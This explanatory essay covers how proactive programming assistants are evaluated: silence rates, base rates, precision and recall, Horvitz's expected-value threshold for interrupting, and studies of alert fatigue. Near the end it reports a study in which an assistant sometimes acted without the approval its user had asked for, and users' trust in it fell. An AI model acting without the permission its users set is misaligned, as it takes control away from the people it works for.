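Bui and Evangelopoulos, of Google Labs, say developers of proactive programming assistants should report which event streams the assistant observed, how it filtered candidate messages, how often it stayed silent, what feedback it collected and whether that feedback changed later decisions. They want developers to publish silence rates with the number of candidate messages the assistant considered but withheld.

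A silence rate is hard to interpret without the candidate count. C is silent in 98% of the day's minutes and B in 99%, and an assistant that is switched off reaches 100%. If C's candidates are the 45 needs and near misses in a day, it acts on an average of 16.5 and withholds 28.5, so its silence rate among candidates is 63%. Of the withheld messages, an average of 28 would have been false alarms and 0.5 would have met a need. A developer can learn this split only by logging withheld messages and labelling a sample of them.

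PARE-Bench and HALO-Arena report how often each model stayed silent, but a silent turn doesn't always mean a message was withheld, because the model may have had none to send. Companies disclose less about their commercial products. Bui and Evangelopoulos searched the public material on five programming assistants and found none that documented a meaningful estimate of how disruptive an interruption would be or treated silence as an explicit choice.

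The main proposed score, Insight Decision Quality, can have the same weakness as accuracy. It scores each decision from 0 to 1 and averages over all decision points, so an assistant that never spoke could score very well over a whole day. It should therefore also be reported with its base rate.

### Choosing a headline figure

When a report gives only one number, the choice of number can decide which assistant wins. A beats B on F1 in the half-and-half test but loses to B over the day. Bui and Evangelopoulos also advise against combining their measures into one ranking number. There are still good reasons to want one, since a person choosing among ten assistants won't study ten tables, and fixing the published score in advance stops a developer from picking the most flattering one afterwards.

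Two numbers work much better than one: needs met per day and false alarms per day.

| Assistant | Needs met, out of 5 | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 48 |
| B | 3.0 | 5 |
| C | 4.5 | 14 |

C is better than A because it meets as many needs with far fewer false alarms. The choice between B and C depends on the user, because C meets 1.5 more needs a day but raises nine more false alarms. Readers can calculate precision from the daily numbers of needs met and false alarms, but they can't work out those numbers from precision alone.

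Some developers might prefer to drop precision and publish only recall and the false positive rate. That would be more honest about what a snapshot test measures, and readers could calculate precision from their own base rates. Brabec and Machlica prefer the ROC curve when a test can't reproduce the real proportions, provided the paper discusses those proportions. They also point out that precision doesn't measure the share of people or moments wrongly affected. An airport, for example, needs to know what percentage of passengers a screening system will send for a detailed search.

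Few readers will calculate precision from the error rates and the base rate. C's overall false positive rate of 1.4% looks excellent, yet three quarters of its alerts are false. The overall rate also depends on the test's mix of near misses and quiet moments. A developer should therefore publish recall and the separate false positive rates for near misses and quiet moments as measurements, and precision as a forecast for a stated base rate.

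Balanced tests are still worth keeping for comparing models, because they contain enough warranted moments to measure recall well and show whether a new version is better at difficult decisions. But people may quote the balanced precision as if it applied to daily use. Publishing C's result as "90% recall, 30% false positives on near misses" would avoid this, because neither figure looks like a forecast of daily precision. The developer should also test every model on the same quiet moments, since the rival to C did better on near misses but worse over the day.

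### When low precision is acceptable

A precision of 0.25 may be excellent for one kind of alert and useless for another. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) set out a way to decide which it is. His example was LookOut, a program that read the email a user had just opened and offered to show the calendar or create an appointment.

Horvitz assigns a value to each of four outcomes: acting or not acting, when the user does or doesn't want the service. Let p be the probability that the user wants it. The expected value of acting is the value of a wanted action times p plus the value of an unwanted action times 1 − p, and the expected value of not acting is calculated the same way. The program should act when acting has the higher expected value. Let g be the gain from acting instead of staying silent when the service is wanted, and h the harm from acting when it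 isn't. The two options are equally good at

p* = h / (h + g)

This has the same form as the single-probability rule recommended earlier in place of PRISM's. If missing a suspicious payment is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, p* is about 1%, so an assistant's payment alerts can be wrong 98 times in 100 and still be worth having. If a useful tip about a keyboard shortcut is worth half as much as an unwanted one is annoying, p* is 67%. C's average precision of 0.25 could combine payment alerts that are right 10% of the time with shortcut tips that are right 40% of the time, even though only the payment alerts would be worth keeping. Developers should therefore report precision separately for each kind of need.

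The threshold also changes with the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises p*, and that a missed need does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite research in which programmers interrupted while fixing a bug took 10 to 15 minutes to recover, and those interrupted during work on architecture or security took 30 to 60 minutes. If five of C's false alarms arrived while a programmer was fixing bugs, the programmer could lose about an hour.

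An assistant can also ask the user first, which is a middle option between acting and staying silent. Suppose acting gains 10 points if the user wants help and loses 10 if not, while asking gains 8 or loses 2. If p is the probability that the user wants help, the assistant should stay silent when p is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.8, and act when it is above 0.8. An unwanted question does much less harm in this example than an unwanted action, but precision counts them equally. Reports should therefore give separate numbers for questions and actions.

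LookOut let users set these thresholds or values themselves. But its classifier was initially trained on about 500 messages relevant to the calendar and 500 that weren't, so its probabilities may have needed correcting for the real base rate first. LookOut also kept learning from each user's email, which could correct the error over time.

### How people respond to frequent false alarms

The calculation so far assumes that users respond to every alert. Safety engineers often set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few dangerous events as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how most of the resulting alarms are false, and operators may respond more slowly or less often. Suppose users come to act on only one payment alert in ten. The benefit of an alert falls by a factor of ten while the annoyance stays the same, so the precision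 needed to justify the alerts rises from 1% to 9%.

The largest dataset comes from medicine. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians, including nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. The median clinician accepted 19% of these reminders. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year.

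The study compared clinicians who received different numbers of reminders, so it can't show that the reminders caused the difference. Clinicians with more reminders may have had patients with more complicated illnesses, although the analysis adjusted for this. Limited time could also explain some of the drop, since a clinician who can act on only one reminder per visit will accept a smaller share when there are more. The researchers didn't check whether individual reminders were appropriate, and used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative ones.

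Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians gradually stopped responding to six newly introduced reminders. This suggests that the number and relevance of alerts matter more than how long people have been receiving them. But they cite a study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Hospital research also points to harm from frequent alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors. The effects were mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in four. Some hospitals had switched alarms off because nurses couldn't cope with them. These counts don't show how large the effects were.

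Experiments with drivers give less consistent results. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers moved over faster at the third warning if the first two had been true than if either had been false. It made no difference whether one or both had been false. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that participants ignored sound cues about road hazards whether or not the cues were highly reliable. It also cites simulator studies in which compliance was similar despite different false alarm rates. There may therefore be no fixed precision below which people stop responding to warnings.

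Timing also affects the response. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, gave 15 professional programmers an assistant that suggested improvements to their code during five days of ordinary work. The programmers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came after they had committed a finished change, but dismissed 62% of those that came after they had declined an AI edit. This supports Bui and Evangelopoulos's warning against counting every dismissal as a false alarm. The assistant intervened 229 times, or about three times per programmer per day, compared with 18 a day for C, so the study can't show how people respond to frequent interruptions.

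Oh and colleagues studied trust by showing 30 people written records of an assistant's behaviour over a simulated week. The assistant always completed the task correctly but sometimes acted without the approval the user had asked for. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale after such behaviour, and rose by only 1.27 when the assistant returned to asking first. The participants were judging someone else's assistant, and its error was acting without permission, not raising a false alarm. If false alarms have a similar effect, users who lose trust in an assistant during a bad morning could fail to regain all of it even if the assistant performs well that afternoon.

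None of these studies varied the number of false alarms from a phone assistant, so they don't give a value of h for one. A developer could measure the effect directly by randomly assigning users to thresholds that produce either about two or about ten false alarms a day and, a month later, comparing how often each group responds to warranted alerts.
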